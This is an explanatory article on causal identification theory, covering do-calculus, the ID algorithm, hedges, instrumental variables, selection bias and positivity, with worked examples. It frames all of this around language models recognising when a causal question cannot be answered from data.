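# Teaching language models to say that data cannot answer a causal question

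## What does it mean that data cannot answer a causal question?

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as whether a drug prevents deaths, whether a training programme gets people into work, or how a higher price would change sales. Some of these questions cannot be answered from the available data, even if the sample is large and the measurements are careful, because different effects can produce exactly the same data. If the data would look the same whether a drug had a large benefit or none, no analysis of them can show which is true. Identification theory is the study of when this happens. This matters for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because people now give them datasets and ask them causal questions.

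### Potential outcomes and estimands

A causal effect is the change in an outcome that would follow from setting a treatment to one value instead of another. A "treatment" is anything that someone could do or withhold, such as a pill, a tax or a course. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces the idea with two heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and is dead five days later, but he would have been alive without it. Hera also receives a transplant and survives, as she would have without it. The transplant affected Zeus's survival but not Hera's.

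Statisticians write $Y(1)$ for a person's outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ for the same person's outcome without it. These are called potential outcomes, and the individual effect is their difference, $Y(1) - Y(0)$. The story about Zeus needs a divine revelation because nobody ever observes both. Zeus got the transplant, so his $Y(0)$ can never be observed. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the potential-outcomes view as turning causal inference into a missing-data problem, in which at least one of the two values is missing for every person.

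Studies therefore usually aim to estimate an average. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean outcome if everyone got the treatment minus the mean outcome if no one did. It is one example of an estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. Another is the effect on the treated, which averages only over the people who took the treatment. This is the relevant estimand for someone who wants to know whether a job-training programme helps the people who enrol. An everyday question like "does it work?" doesn't specify the estimand, and the effect can be positive for one estimand and negative for another.

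### Structural causal models and the do-notation

A structural causal model (SCM) specifies how potential outcomes are produced, which potential outcomes alone leave open. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM by four parts: the variables under study, background variables from outside the model, a probability distribution over those background variables, and an equation for each variable under study that computes its value from other variables. A causal graph leaves out the arithmetic and shows only which variables each equation uses. An arrow runs from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it directly. Drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero. Leaving one out is a stronger assumption because it rules out any direct influence, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl stresses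 in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009).

To represent an action, one deletes the equation for the treatment, writes a constant in its place and leaves every other equation alone. The notation $do(X=1)$ stands for this operation, and $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ for the probability of the outcome $Y=1$ if everyone in the population got the treatment. For a yes-or-no outcome,

$$\text{ATE} = P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) - P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0)).$$

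The more familiar $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$, with no "do", is the share of people who had that outcome among those who happened to take the treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug whose users survive more often than non-users, although giving it to everyone would lower survival. The drug helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop in this model. As a result, 74% of those who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. If the prescribing equation is replaced with "everyone takes it", survival is 25%; with "no one takes it", survival is 40%. The average effect over all patients (the ATE) is therefore −0.15. The same equations give an average effect of about +0.14 over only the patients who got the drug,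 because doctors mostly chose patients it helps.

### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. Questions of association are about what seeing one thing implies about another. For example, sales records are enough to show that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention are about what would happen under an action, such as doubling the price. Old sales records do not settle that, since customers may react differently than they did in the circumstances that led to earlier price rises. Counterfactual questions, at the top level, are about what would have happened otherwise in a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether a headache that stopped after someone took aspirin would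 have stopped without it.

The upper two levels, interventions and counterfactuals, are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a player who can win $10,000 by predicting a coin toss, guesses heads and loses. On average, guessing heads does as well as guessing tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But because this toss came up tails, the player would have won $10,000 by guessing tails.

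Information from a lower level does not in general determine the answers to questions at a higher one. Passive observation cannot yield interventional quantities, in Pearl's words, "regardless of how big the data". Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any SCM, there is a second SCM that generates the same observational distribution but gives different answers about interventions. For all but a vanishingly small set of models, interventional data also fails to determine the answers to counterfactual questions. They add that causal inference can still be possible. It requires something besides the data, usually partial knowledge of the graph.

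### Two worlds with one table

A small example makes the problem concrete. Half the people in some population take a treatment. Of those who take it, 80% recover; of those who do not, 40% recover. Per 1,000 people the table looks like this:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 400 | 100 |
| Untreated | 200 | 300 |

In world A, a coin toss decided who got the treatment, and the treatment raises each person's chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.8, so the average treatment effect (ATE) is 0.4.

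In world B, half the people have a trait that nobody recorded. Everyone with the trait takes the treatment and no one else does. People with the trait recover with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.4, whether or not they take the treatment. The recovery rate would therefore be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 if everyone took the treatment and also if no one did, so the ATE is 0. The trait is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes their association differ from the causal effect.

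Both worlds generate the same table, cell for cell.

The formal definition of identifiability generalises from cases like this. Let $A$ be the assumptions, $P(M)$ the distribution of the observed variables that a model $M$ generates, and $Q(M)$ the value of the estimand in that model. In Pearl's 2009 survey, $Q$ is identifiable given $A$ if, for every two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ that satisfy $A$,

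$$P(M_1) = P(M_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(M_1) = Q(M_2).$$

An effect is identifiable if every two models that fit the assumptions and produce the same observed distribution give the same value for it, so a single pair that gives different values proves non-identifiability. Any method of analysis, whether a regression, a neural network or an experienced epidemiologist's judgment with no other information, takes the table as its input. The table is identical in worlds A and B, so the method has no basis for answering 0.4 in one and 0 in the other. If it returns a single number, that number is wrong in at least one of them.

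The two models must satisfy the same assumptions, and these do. Both fit the graph in which treatment may affect recovery and a hidden trait may affect both. In world A the trait has no effect on either, and in world B treatment has no effect on recovery. The problem isn't specific to the figures 80 and 40. In *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) prove that for this graph the effect is unidentifiable from every table without empty cells. They also construct a larger graph for which the effect is unidentifiable in general, but all the compatible models agree on it for some distributions.

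Examples cannot prove that an effect *is* identifiable, because however many models give the same effect, another that fits the data could give a different one. The usual proof derives a formula for the effect that uses only observed quantities, and graphical tests can show when such a formula exists.

The absence of an association is no safer to interpret causally than a strong association. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The treatment does nothing in one model, but in the other, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters.

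Even in world A, where the table gives the ATE once we know about the coin toss, the data may be unable to answer a counterfactual question, such as how many people recover with the treatment who would have stayed ill without it. The treatment might rescue 40% of the population and harm no one, or it might rescue 60% and harm 20% who would have recovered without it. In both cases 80% recover with the treatment and 40% without, so even a perfect experiment that recorded only treatment and recovery could not distinguish between them.

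### Why more data does not help

The economist Tjalling Koopmans, in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), split inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution behind them, and the second goes from that distribution to the structure that generated it. Estimation here refers to the first step, which is difficult because samples are finite. Identification concerns the second step, and one studies it by assuming that the distribution is already known.

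In the example, the two kinds of uncertainty respond differently to a larger sample. With 1,000 people, the difference in recovery rates has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.055. With 100,000 people, the margin is about ±0.0055. The estimate converges to 0.4 in both worlds. That is the true effect in world A, but the true effect in world B is 0, so the extra 99,000 rows there only increase confidence in a wrong number. As Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, more data of the same kind does not solve an identification problem. Solving it requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

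An effect can be identifiable and still be impractical to estimate well. Identifiability means that each distribution determines a single effect. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, argue that estimating an effect from data also requires stability, which means that a small error in the distribution does not greatly change the answer.

An analyst can, however, get an identifiable effect right without knowing the true model. In *Estimating Causal Effects in Gaussian Linear SCMs with Finite Data*, Maiti and Jain (2025) simulated 10,000 observations from a linear model with a hidden confounder and fitted its parameters, although more than one setting of the parameters may fit such data. The fitted model put the mean outcome under an intervention at 0.739, close to the true value of 0.74. This can work because every model with the right graph and the right distribution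 gives the same answer for an identifiable effect. In the two-worlds example, the answer depends on which model the algorithm finds.

### The verdict depends on the assumptions

If an analyst knows that a lottery decided who got the treatment, World B violates the assumptions and can be ruled out, so the effect must be 0.4. If the analyst knows only that people chose for themselves, both worlds remain possible and the effect is unidentifiable. The table is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the table alone whether the effect is identifiable.

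Knowledge too detailed for a causal graph to express can also affect what the data identify. Chen and Darwiche study constraints such as "the hidden trait makes no difference to recovery among people who take the treatment". If that were true here, the recovery rate if everyone were treated would have to be 80%, the figure already in the table. The rate if no one were treated would still be undetermined, so the data would identify only one of the two terms in the ATE.

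Data can sometimes refute causal assumptions, but they cannot confirm them. If $Z$ affects $X$, $X$ affects $Y$ and there are no other causal links or hidden common causes, then $Z$ and $Y$ must be unrelated among people with the same $X$, and a dataset can show that they are related. A table of treatment and recovery alone cannot refute the assumption that treatment was assigned by lottery, because any four numbers are compatible with it. Pearl compares causal assumptions with Bayesian priors, the probabilities an analyst starts with before seeing the data. A larger sample tends to reduce the influence of a prior but not that of a causal assumption.

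This is a particular problem for language models because they now run whole data analyses, from loading the file and choosing a method to writing the code and reporting the result in fluent prose. Given the table above, a model might well report that the treatment raises recovery by 40 percentage points. In world B that is false, even though the subtraction is right, a second run of the code gives the same figure, and the margin of error is small. The mistake is in an assumption about how people came to take the treatment, which the answer may never mention. Human authors set a poor example; Hernán and Robins complain that the scientific literature is full of studies that state neither their causal question nor their assumptions. Pearl's 2018 essay sketches an inference program that, if the assumptions yield no formula for the query, reports that the query is non-identifiable and stops with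 a failure. A language model has no such rule built in, and whether it stops depends largely on what its training has rewarded.

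## When does unmeasured confounding block an answer?

Worlds A and B could produce the same table because nobody had recorded the trait that affected both treatment and recovery. Analysts can often remove the distortion caused by a confounder they have measured. An unmeasured confounder is more serious, but it does not always make the effect unidentifiable. Whether it does depends on its position in the causal graph, and an algorithm can decide this in every case.

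### Adjusting for a measured confounder

Suppose half the patients in a hospital have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The recovery rates are:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 30% |
| Mild | 90% | 70% |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both groups. Yet 58% of all treated patients recover, compared with 62% of untreated patients, so a raw comparison makes the drug look slightly harmful. Treated patients do worse overall because most of them were severely ill before treatment.

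Adjustment corrects this by averaging the rates within each group, using the mix of patients in the whole population as weights. If everyone got the drug, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% would recover. If no one did, 50% would. In general, with $Z$ for the variables that the analyst adjusts for,

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

The formula is right only for some choices of $Z$, which the graph identifies. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. Whether a path carries an association depends on the variables between its ends. In a chain ($A \to B \to C$) or a fork ($A \leftarrow B \to C$), the path carries an association unless the analyst blocks it by holding $B$ fixed. A collider ($A \to B \leftarrow C$) blocks the path unless the analyst opens it by holding $B$ or one of its effects fixed. For example, flat batteries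 and empty tanks may be unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

A back-door path starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment and can create an association that has nothing to do with the treatment's effect. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) explain the back-door criterion in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*. The adjustment set $Z$ must block every back-door path from treatment to outcome. It must also contain nothing that the treatment affects, because adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can remove part of the effect we want to estimate.

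Adjusting for everything recorded before treatment can also introduce bias. Suppose one hidden variable affects the treatment and a recorded variable $Z$, and another affects $Z$ and the outcome. $Z$ is then a collider, and adjusting for it opens a path between treatment and outcome that was otherwise closed.

If there are no unmeasured confounders, every causal effect is identifiable. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, note that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the data include all the direct causes of the treatment.

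### Getting round an unmeasured confounder

Analysts cannot group people by a confounder that was not recorded. They may still be able to identify the treatment's effect if the data include the variables through which the treatment works.

In this example, a vaccine protects people only by giving them antibodies. Cautious people are more likely to get vaccinated, and they also avoid crowds, so they would catch fewer infections anyway. Nobody measured caution. In the graph, vaccination ($X$) affects antibodies ($M$), antibodies affect whether people stay well ($Y$), and caution affects both $X$ and $Y$.

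Each link of the chain is identifiable on its own. For the effect of vaccination on antibodies, the only back-door path is $X \leftarrow \text{caution} \to Y \leftarrow M$, which the collider at $Y$ blocks. The raw comparison is therefore correct, and $P(m \mid do(x)) = P(m \mid x)$. For the effect of antibodies on staying well there is an open back-door path, $M \leftarrow X \leftarrow \text{caution} \to Y$, but vaccination lies on it, so adjusting for vaccination blocks it:

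$$P(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x').$$

Since vaccination can affect $Y$ only through antibodies, the links combine into the front-door formula:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x').$$

Here $x$ is the value that the action imposes, while $x'$ runs over the values that people chose for themselves. Suppose that half the population is vaccinated, that 90% of the vaccinated and 10% of the unvaccinated have antibodies, and that these shares stay well:

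| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| No antibodies | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If everyone had antibodies, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 of people would stay well. If no one had them, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4 would. Vaccinating everyone would give antibodies to 90%, so 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67 would stay well. If no one were vaccinated, 10% would have antibodies, so 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43 would stay well. Vaccination therefore raises the proportion who stay well by 0.24.

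The raw difference is much larger, at 0.44. The proportion who stay well is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 among the vaccinated and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33 among the unvaccinated. The extra 0.20 appears in the table, where vaccinated people stay well 20 percentage points more often than unvaccinated people *with the same antibody status*. In this graph, only caution can explain that difference.

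This explanation depends on the graph having no arrow straight from vaccination to staying well. If the vaccine might also work through immune cells that nobody measured, the graph needs that arrow, and the vaccine could have caused the 20-point gap. The same figures would then fit both an effect of 0.44 with no confounding and an effect of 0.24 with confounding, so the effect would be unidentifiable. The formula also fails if caution affects antibodies by some route other than vaccination, for example because cautious people have had fewer past infections.

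*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 1994, uses smoking as an example. The tobacco industry had suggested that an unobserved genotype causes both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, measuring the tar would identify smoking's effect on cancer despite the genotype. Pearl remarks that most statisticians had considered it useless or even harmful to measure variables between a treatment and its outcome.

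### The do-calculus

The vaccine problem needed a separate argument for each step. The same paper by Pearl gives a general method, the do-calculus, for turning an expression that contains a "do" into one that contains only observed quantities. It consists of three rules, each with a condition to check on the graph:

- **Adding or dropping an observation.** One may ignore an observed variable if the other known variables block every path between it and the outcome, once the actions have cut the arrows into whatever they set.
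- **Swapping an action for an observation.** Setting a variable to a value and merely seeing it at that value are interchangeable if the other known variables block every back-door path from it to the outcome.
- **Adding or dropping an action.** One may ignore an action if no open path leads from the variable it sets to the outcome, once the action has cut the arrows into that variable. The condition is stricter if the analyst also conditions on one of that variable's consequences.

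The front-door formula follows from these rules and ordinary probability. The swap rule gives $P(m \mid do(x)) = P(m \mid x)$. It also lets the analyst replace *seeing* antibodies with *setting* them in $P(y \mid m, do(x))$. Once antibodies are set, vaccination can no longer affect the outcome, so the analyst can drop $do(x)$. This leaves $P(y \mid do(m))$, which the analyst can compute by adjusting for $X$.

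The rules don't specify the order in which to apply them. If an analyst tries for a week and finds no derivation, the effect may be unidentifiable, or the analyst may have missed one.

### The ID algorithm

Tian and Pearl made the search systematic. They leave hidden variables out of the graph and put a two-headed arrow between any two measured variables that share a hidden cause. They then sort the measured variables into c-components (short for "confounded components"). Two variables share a c-component if a chain of two-headed arrows connects them. In the vaccine graph, vaccination and staying well form one c-component and antibodies form another. The distribution of the data is a product of one factor per c-component, and the data determine every factor.

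The effect of a single variable $X$ on all the other variables together is therefore identifiable exactly when no chain of two-headed arrows links $X$ to a variable that it directly affects. In the vaccine graph, confounding between vaccination and staying well does not block identification because vaccination directly affects only antibodies, which are in the other c-component. For the effect of $X$ on one chosen outcome, this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

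Shpitser and Pearl built on this work to produce the ID algorithm, which settles the matter for any set of treatments and outcomes. Its input is a graph and an effect. At each step it carries out the first of these seven instructions that applies:

1. If no action remains, read the answer off the data.
2. Discard every variable that is neither an outcome nor a direct or indirect cause of one.
3. If some other variable can no longer affect the outcome once the treatment is set, treat it as set too.
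4. Remove the set variables from the graph. If the rest fall into several c-components, solve a separate problem for each, multiply the answers, and sum over the variables that the question does not mention.
5. If the rest form a single c-component, and the whole graph including the set variables is also a single c-component, stop and report failure.
6. If the rest form a c-component of the whole graph, no hidden cause links them to the set variables. Replace acting with observing and return the resulting formula.
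7. Otherwise the rest lie inside a larger c-component that contains some of the set variables. Use the data to fix the variables outside it, and start again inside it.

In the vaccine problem, removing vaccination leaves antibodies and staying well, which share no hidden cause, so instruction 4 splits the question into two problems. For antibodies, the algorithm discards staying well, because it does not cause antibodies, and returns $P(m \mid x)$. Staying well shares a c-component with vaccination, so the algorithm fixes antibodies and restarts with those two variables. With antibodies fixed, vaccination can no longer affect staying well, so the algorithm averages over vaccination and returns $\sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')P(x')$. Multiplying the two results and summing over $m$ gives the front-door formula.

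The ID algorithm is fast. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026) bound its number of steps in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, and the bound is 102 for an identifiable effect in a graph of ten variables. Free software implements the algorithm, including the package documented in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018). Anyone who builds a synthetic problem from a known graph can therefore compute, quickly and with free software, an oracle label that records whether the effect is identifiable from that graph.

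### Failure and the hedge

The smallest graph on which the algorithm fails has two measured variables, $X$ and $Y$. $X$ causes $Y$, and an unmeasured variable causes both. The algorithm has no variables to discard and no others to set. Removing $X$ leaves only $Y$, which is a single c-component. The whole graph is also a single c-component, because the unmeasured variable joins $X$ to $Y$. Instruction 5 therefore applies, and the algorithm reports failure.

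Worlds A and B fit this graph and have different ATEs, so the failure is justified. Shpitser and Pearl use another pair of models to prove that $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ is unidentifiable too. In both models, each person gets the treatment if a hidden fair coin lands heads. In the first model, the outcome occurs exactly when a person's treatment disagrees with the coin. In the second, the outcome never occurs. As long as treatment follows the coin, both models produce the same data, in which half the people get the treatment and nobody has the outcome. If someone treats everybody, treatment disagrees with the coin for the half whose coins landed tails, so that half has the outcome in the first model, while nobody has it in the second.

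The general form of this obstacle is a hedge, which consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other. Hidden common causes connect the variables within each group. The arrows in both groups lead to the same final variables, each of which is an outcome or leads to one without passing through the treatment. The outer group contains at least one treatment variable, and the inner group contains none. In the smallest case, the inner group is $Y$ alone and the outer group is $X$ and $Y$.

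The coin argument extends to every hedge. Let each hidden cause be a fair coin, and let each measured variable indicate whether an odd or an even number of its direct causes equal 1. Every coin reaches the final variables by two routes, so it counts twice and cancels out. Setting the treatment cuts one of the two routes for some coin, so that coin no longer cancels. A second model, in which the inner variables do not depend on the outer ones, produces the same data, but in that model setting the treatment does not affect the final variables.

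When the ID algorithm fails, it returns the two graphs from its last step. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) explains that an analyst can construct a hedge from these graphs, though they are not always a hedge themselves. The hedge gives others a proof they can check that the effect cannot be identified.

### What completeness adds

An algorithm that looks for a formula for a causal effect is sound if every formula it returns is correct. It is complete if it finds a formula whenever one exists. If a complete algorithm fails to find a formula, none exists, so no statistical method can recover the effect from the given data and assumptions alone.

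Pearl's original paper called the three rules of the do-calculus only "possibly complete". In 2006, two pairs of researchers independently proved that the rules are complete, meaning that every identifiable effect can be derived from them. Shpitser and Pearl proved that the ID algorithm is complete and that each of its steps follows from the do-calculus, and their 2008 paper brings these results together. Huang and Valtorta (2012) did the same for their own algorithm in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, first presented in 2006. Huang and Valtorta also showed that the rule about observations follows from the other two.

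Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm was right, but their papers misstated the condition for an effect to be unidentifiable. They wrote that an effect is unidentifiable if the graph contains a hedge for some of the treatments and some of the outcomes. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the effect of setting two variables together is identifiable, while the effect of setting only one of them is not. The correct condition is a hedge for the effect in question. The error would matter to anyone producing training labels, because a program that searched for hedges under the old wording would mark some answerable questions as unanswerable.

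The completeness theorem takes the graph as given, so a wrong graph can produce a wrong verdict. It also allows the variables to depend on each other in any way, including through coin-matching rules that would be implausible in medicine. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, point out that many effects that are unidentifiable under these assumptions may become identifiable if the analyst also assumes, for example, that the relationships are linear.

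### What an instrument does and does not identify

Instruments are the most familiar case of this. An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no unmeasured cause with the outcome. Suppose a lottery offers places on a training course. Seventy percent of the winners enrol, and 20% of the losers get onto the course some other way. A year later, the winners earn an average of $530 a week and the losers $500. Unmeasured motivation affects both enrolment and earnings. The lottery is an instrument for the effect of the course on earnings.

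The ID algorithm still fails after the lottery is added to the graph, because enrolment affects earnings and shares a hidden cause with them. This is the smallest hedge again, and the lottery does not remove it. The economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist made the same point in 1994, writing that a valid instrument "is not enough to identify *any* average treatment effect" (quoted in *Bridging Methodologies*, 2024).

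People may respond to the lottery in opposite ways. Compliers enrol only if they win, and defiers enrol only if they lose. Suppose that in a different population 40% are compliers, who gain $20 a week from the course, and 20% are defiers, who gain $40. Winning then changes average weekly earnings by 0.4 × $20 − 0.2 × $40 = $0, although everyone whose enrolment depends on the lottery benefits from the course.

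Imbens and Angrist's solution was to assume monotonicity, which here means that there are no defiers. The 20% of losers who enrol must then be always-takers, who would enrol in any case, and the 30% of winners who stay away must be never-takers. The remaining 50% are compliers. Winning changes nothing for always-takers and never-takers, so the $30 difference in earnings comes entirely from the compliers. As *Instrumental Variables* (2014) sets out, their average effect is

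$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[X \mid Z=1] - E[X \mid Z=0]} = \frac{530-500}{0.7-0.2} = \$60 \text{ a week},$$

where $Z=1$ means winning the lottery. Economists call this the local average treatment effect, or LATE.

Monotonicity doesn't identify the ATE. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that the data never show what always-takers would earn without the course or what never-takers would earn with it. The same data can therefore fit a positive or a negative ATE. If the course does nothing for either group, the ATE is 0.5 × $60 = $30. If always-takers gain $60 but never-takers would lose $200, perhaps by giving up better work, the ATE is $30 + 0.2 × $60 − 0.3 × $200 = −$18.

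Now assume instead that the course changes everyone's earnings by the same amount $\beta$. A person's earnings are $Y = \beta X + U$, where $X$ is 1 for those who enrol and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is what the person would earn without the course. The lottery is random, so $U$ has the same average among winners and losers. Subtracting the losers' average earnings from the winners' gives $530 - 500 = \beta(0.7 - 0.2)$, so the ATE is $\beta = \$60$. For a treatment that comes in amounts, such as hours of training, the effect must also be linear, meaning each extra hour adds the same amount.

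*Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) describes another option, which doesn't require monotonicity. If the average effect among those who enrol is the same for winners and losers, the data identify the effect on the treated, but not the ATE, because nobody knows what the people who didn't enrol would have earned with the course.

| Assumption added to the instrument | What the $60 measures |
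|---|---|
| None | No average effect in particular |
| Monotonicity | The average effect among compliers |
| Same average effect among enrolled winners and enrolled losers | The effect on the treated |
| Linear effect, the same for everyone | The ATE |

The arithmetic is the same in every row. Assuming a constant effect makes the ATE identifiable because it rules out every model in which the course helps some people more than others, including those with ATEs of $30 and −$18. The ID algorithm cannot use this assumption because a causal graph cannot express it.

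These assumptions may not hold. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) describes assumptions of uniform effects as often implausible or hard to verify, so it computes a range for the ATE without them. For example, people who turn down a free course may well have reason to think it would not help them.

Monotonicity holds if losers had no way onto the course, because there could then be no defiers. It is more doubtful when researchers use the random assignment of court cases to judges as an instrument for prison, since a judge who is harsher overall may still be more lenient than other judges towards some kinds of defendant. According to *Instrumental Variables*, a few defiers cause little bias if compliers greatly outnumber them. Researchers disagree about how useful the compliers' effect is, since nobody can say for certain who the compliers are.

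A question that mentions an instrument and asks for the average treatment effect cannot be answered as it stands, but it can be if it also says that the effect is linear and the same for everyone. Language models often overlook this. In the *CausalDS* tests (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), when models claimed identification without support, they usually relied on an instrument.

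## How do selection, missing overlap and an unknown graph block an answer?

An effect can be unidentifiable for reasons other than unmeasured confounding. The people missing from a dataset may differ from the people in it. Some kinds of people may always get the treatment, which leaves no untreated people like them for comparison. The analyst may not know which way the arrows in the causal graph point. Even a perfect experiment cannot answer some questions about individuals.

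### Selection bias

Someone tosses two fair coins many times and records the result only if at least one coin shows heads. In the recorded pairs, the second coin always shows heads when the first shows tails, but only about half the time when the first shows heads. A reader who did not know the rule might think that one coin influenced the other.

Both coins affect whether a pair enters the record, so entry is a collider. Holding a collider fixed opens a path between its causes. In a dataset, entry is already fixed before any analysis starts, because the dataset contains only the cases that were recorded.

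Random assignment does not solve the problem, as Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, point out. Suppose a lottery gives 1,000 people a training course and leaves another 1,000 without it. A year later, a survey asks all of them whether they have a well-paid job:

| | Replied, well paid | Replied, badly paid | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 450 | 50 | 500 |
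| No course | 225 | 75 | 700 |

Among those who replied, 90% of the course group and 75% of the other group are well paid, a difference of 15 percentage points. This is the true effect if the course raises the share of well-paid people from 75% to 90% and replying depends only on the course, with 50% of those who took it and 30% of the rest replying. But the same table could also arise if the course raises the share from 25% to 50%, an effect of 25 points, and replying depends only on pay, with 90% of well-paid people and 10% of badly paid people replying.

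*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves when selected data alone determine $P(y \mid x)$, the outcome rate at each treatment level in the whole population. They do so exactly when selection is independent of the outcome among people with the same treatment. In a randomised trial these rates give the causal effect, so an analyst who knows that only the course affected whether people replied can report an effect of 15 points. If pay may also have affected whether they replied, no method can recover the effect from the replies alone, however many there are.

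Data affected by selection may still support a weaker conclusion. If only pay affects replying, and well-paid people are nine times as likely to reply, selection multiplies the odds of being well paid by nine in both groups. The ratio between the two groups' odds is therefore 3 in both the survey (9 to 1 against 3 to 1) and the population (1 to 1 against 1 to 3). This is why case-control studies, which recruit people according to whether they have a disease, can estimate an odds ratio. Bareinboim and Pearl give the exact condition the graph must meet for the odds ratio to be recoverable.

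*Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, by Bareinboim and Tian, treats confounding and selection together. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) restates one of that paper's conditions for a graph of observable variables. The selected data alone cannot give the treatment's effect if the outcome, or any variable that affects the outcome by some route that avoids the treatment, also affects selection.

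Outside data on the whole population can help. Suppose that half of all adults are under 50, but that 80% of the volunteers in a drug trial are. The drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points in the younger group and 30 in the older one. The average effect among the volunteers is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points, while in the population it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20. The trial supplies the effect at each age and a census supplies the ages:

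$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z, S=1)\,P(z),$$

where $S=1$ marks the people in the study and $Z$ is age.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl show that this formula is correct under conditions that extend the back-door criterion. In the simplest case, where the treatment affects nothing in $Z$, the set $Z$ must block every back-door path, and selection must be independent of the outcome among people with the same treatment and the same $Z$. The analyst needs data on $Z$ from both the study and the population, but doesn't need to know who in the population took the drug. The formula fails if, among people of the same age, healthier people are more likely to volunteer and to recover.

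The choice of $Z$ matters even between sets that remove confounding equally well, because sometimes only one of them separates selection from the outcome. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and the do-calculus can recover some effects that it misses.

Stronger assumptions can also make a question answerable. According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), nothing can correct the selection bias in a standard model of women's labour supply without assumptions about the form of the equations. The economist James Heckman's two-step method corrects this bias by assuming that the relationships are linear and the noise follows a normal distribution.

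### No overlap between treated and untreated people

Suppose half the patients in a hospital are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to every severely ill patient, and half of them recover. Among the mildly ill, 90% of those who take the drug recover, compared with 70% of those who don't. There is no unmeasured confounder, so it seems the analyst can adjust for severity.

But the adjustment formula requires the recovery rate among untreated severe patients, and the hospital's records include no such patients. The records are consistent with either 30% or 70% of severe patients recovering without the drug. The ATE would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 at the first rate and 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0 at the second.

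The condition that fails here is positivity, also called overlap. For every treatment value $x$ in the comparison and every combination $z$ of the adjustment variables that occurs in the population,

$$P(X=x \mid Z=z) > 0.$$

Real treatment rules often violate the overlap assumption. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of patients who reach hospital more than 24 hours after a stroke. Current guidelines make them ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs.

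An empty cell in a table does not prove that the condition fails. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) describes a sample in which one group contains 15 treated people and no untreated ones. If people of that kind can never go untreated, the ATE is unidentifiable. But if each has a 1% chance of going untreated, a group of 15 would contain no untreated people about 86% of the time. The effect is then identifiable, and a large enough sample would fill the cell. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how people come to be treated.

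Adjusting for more variables makes overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no variables divide people into 1,024 groups, and each group needs both treated and untreated members. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) notes that extra variables may improve control of confounding while making positivity harder to satisfy.

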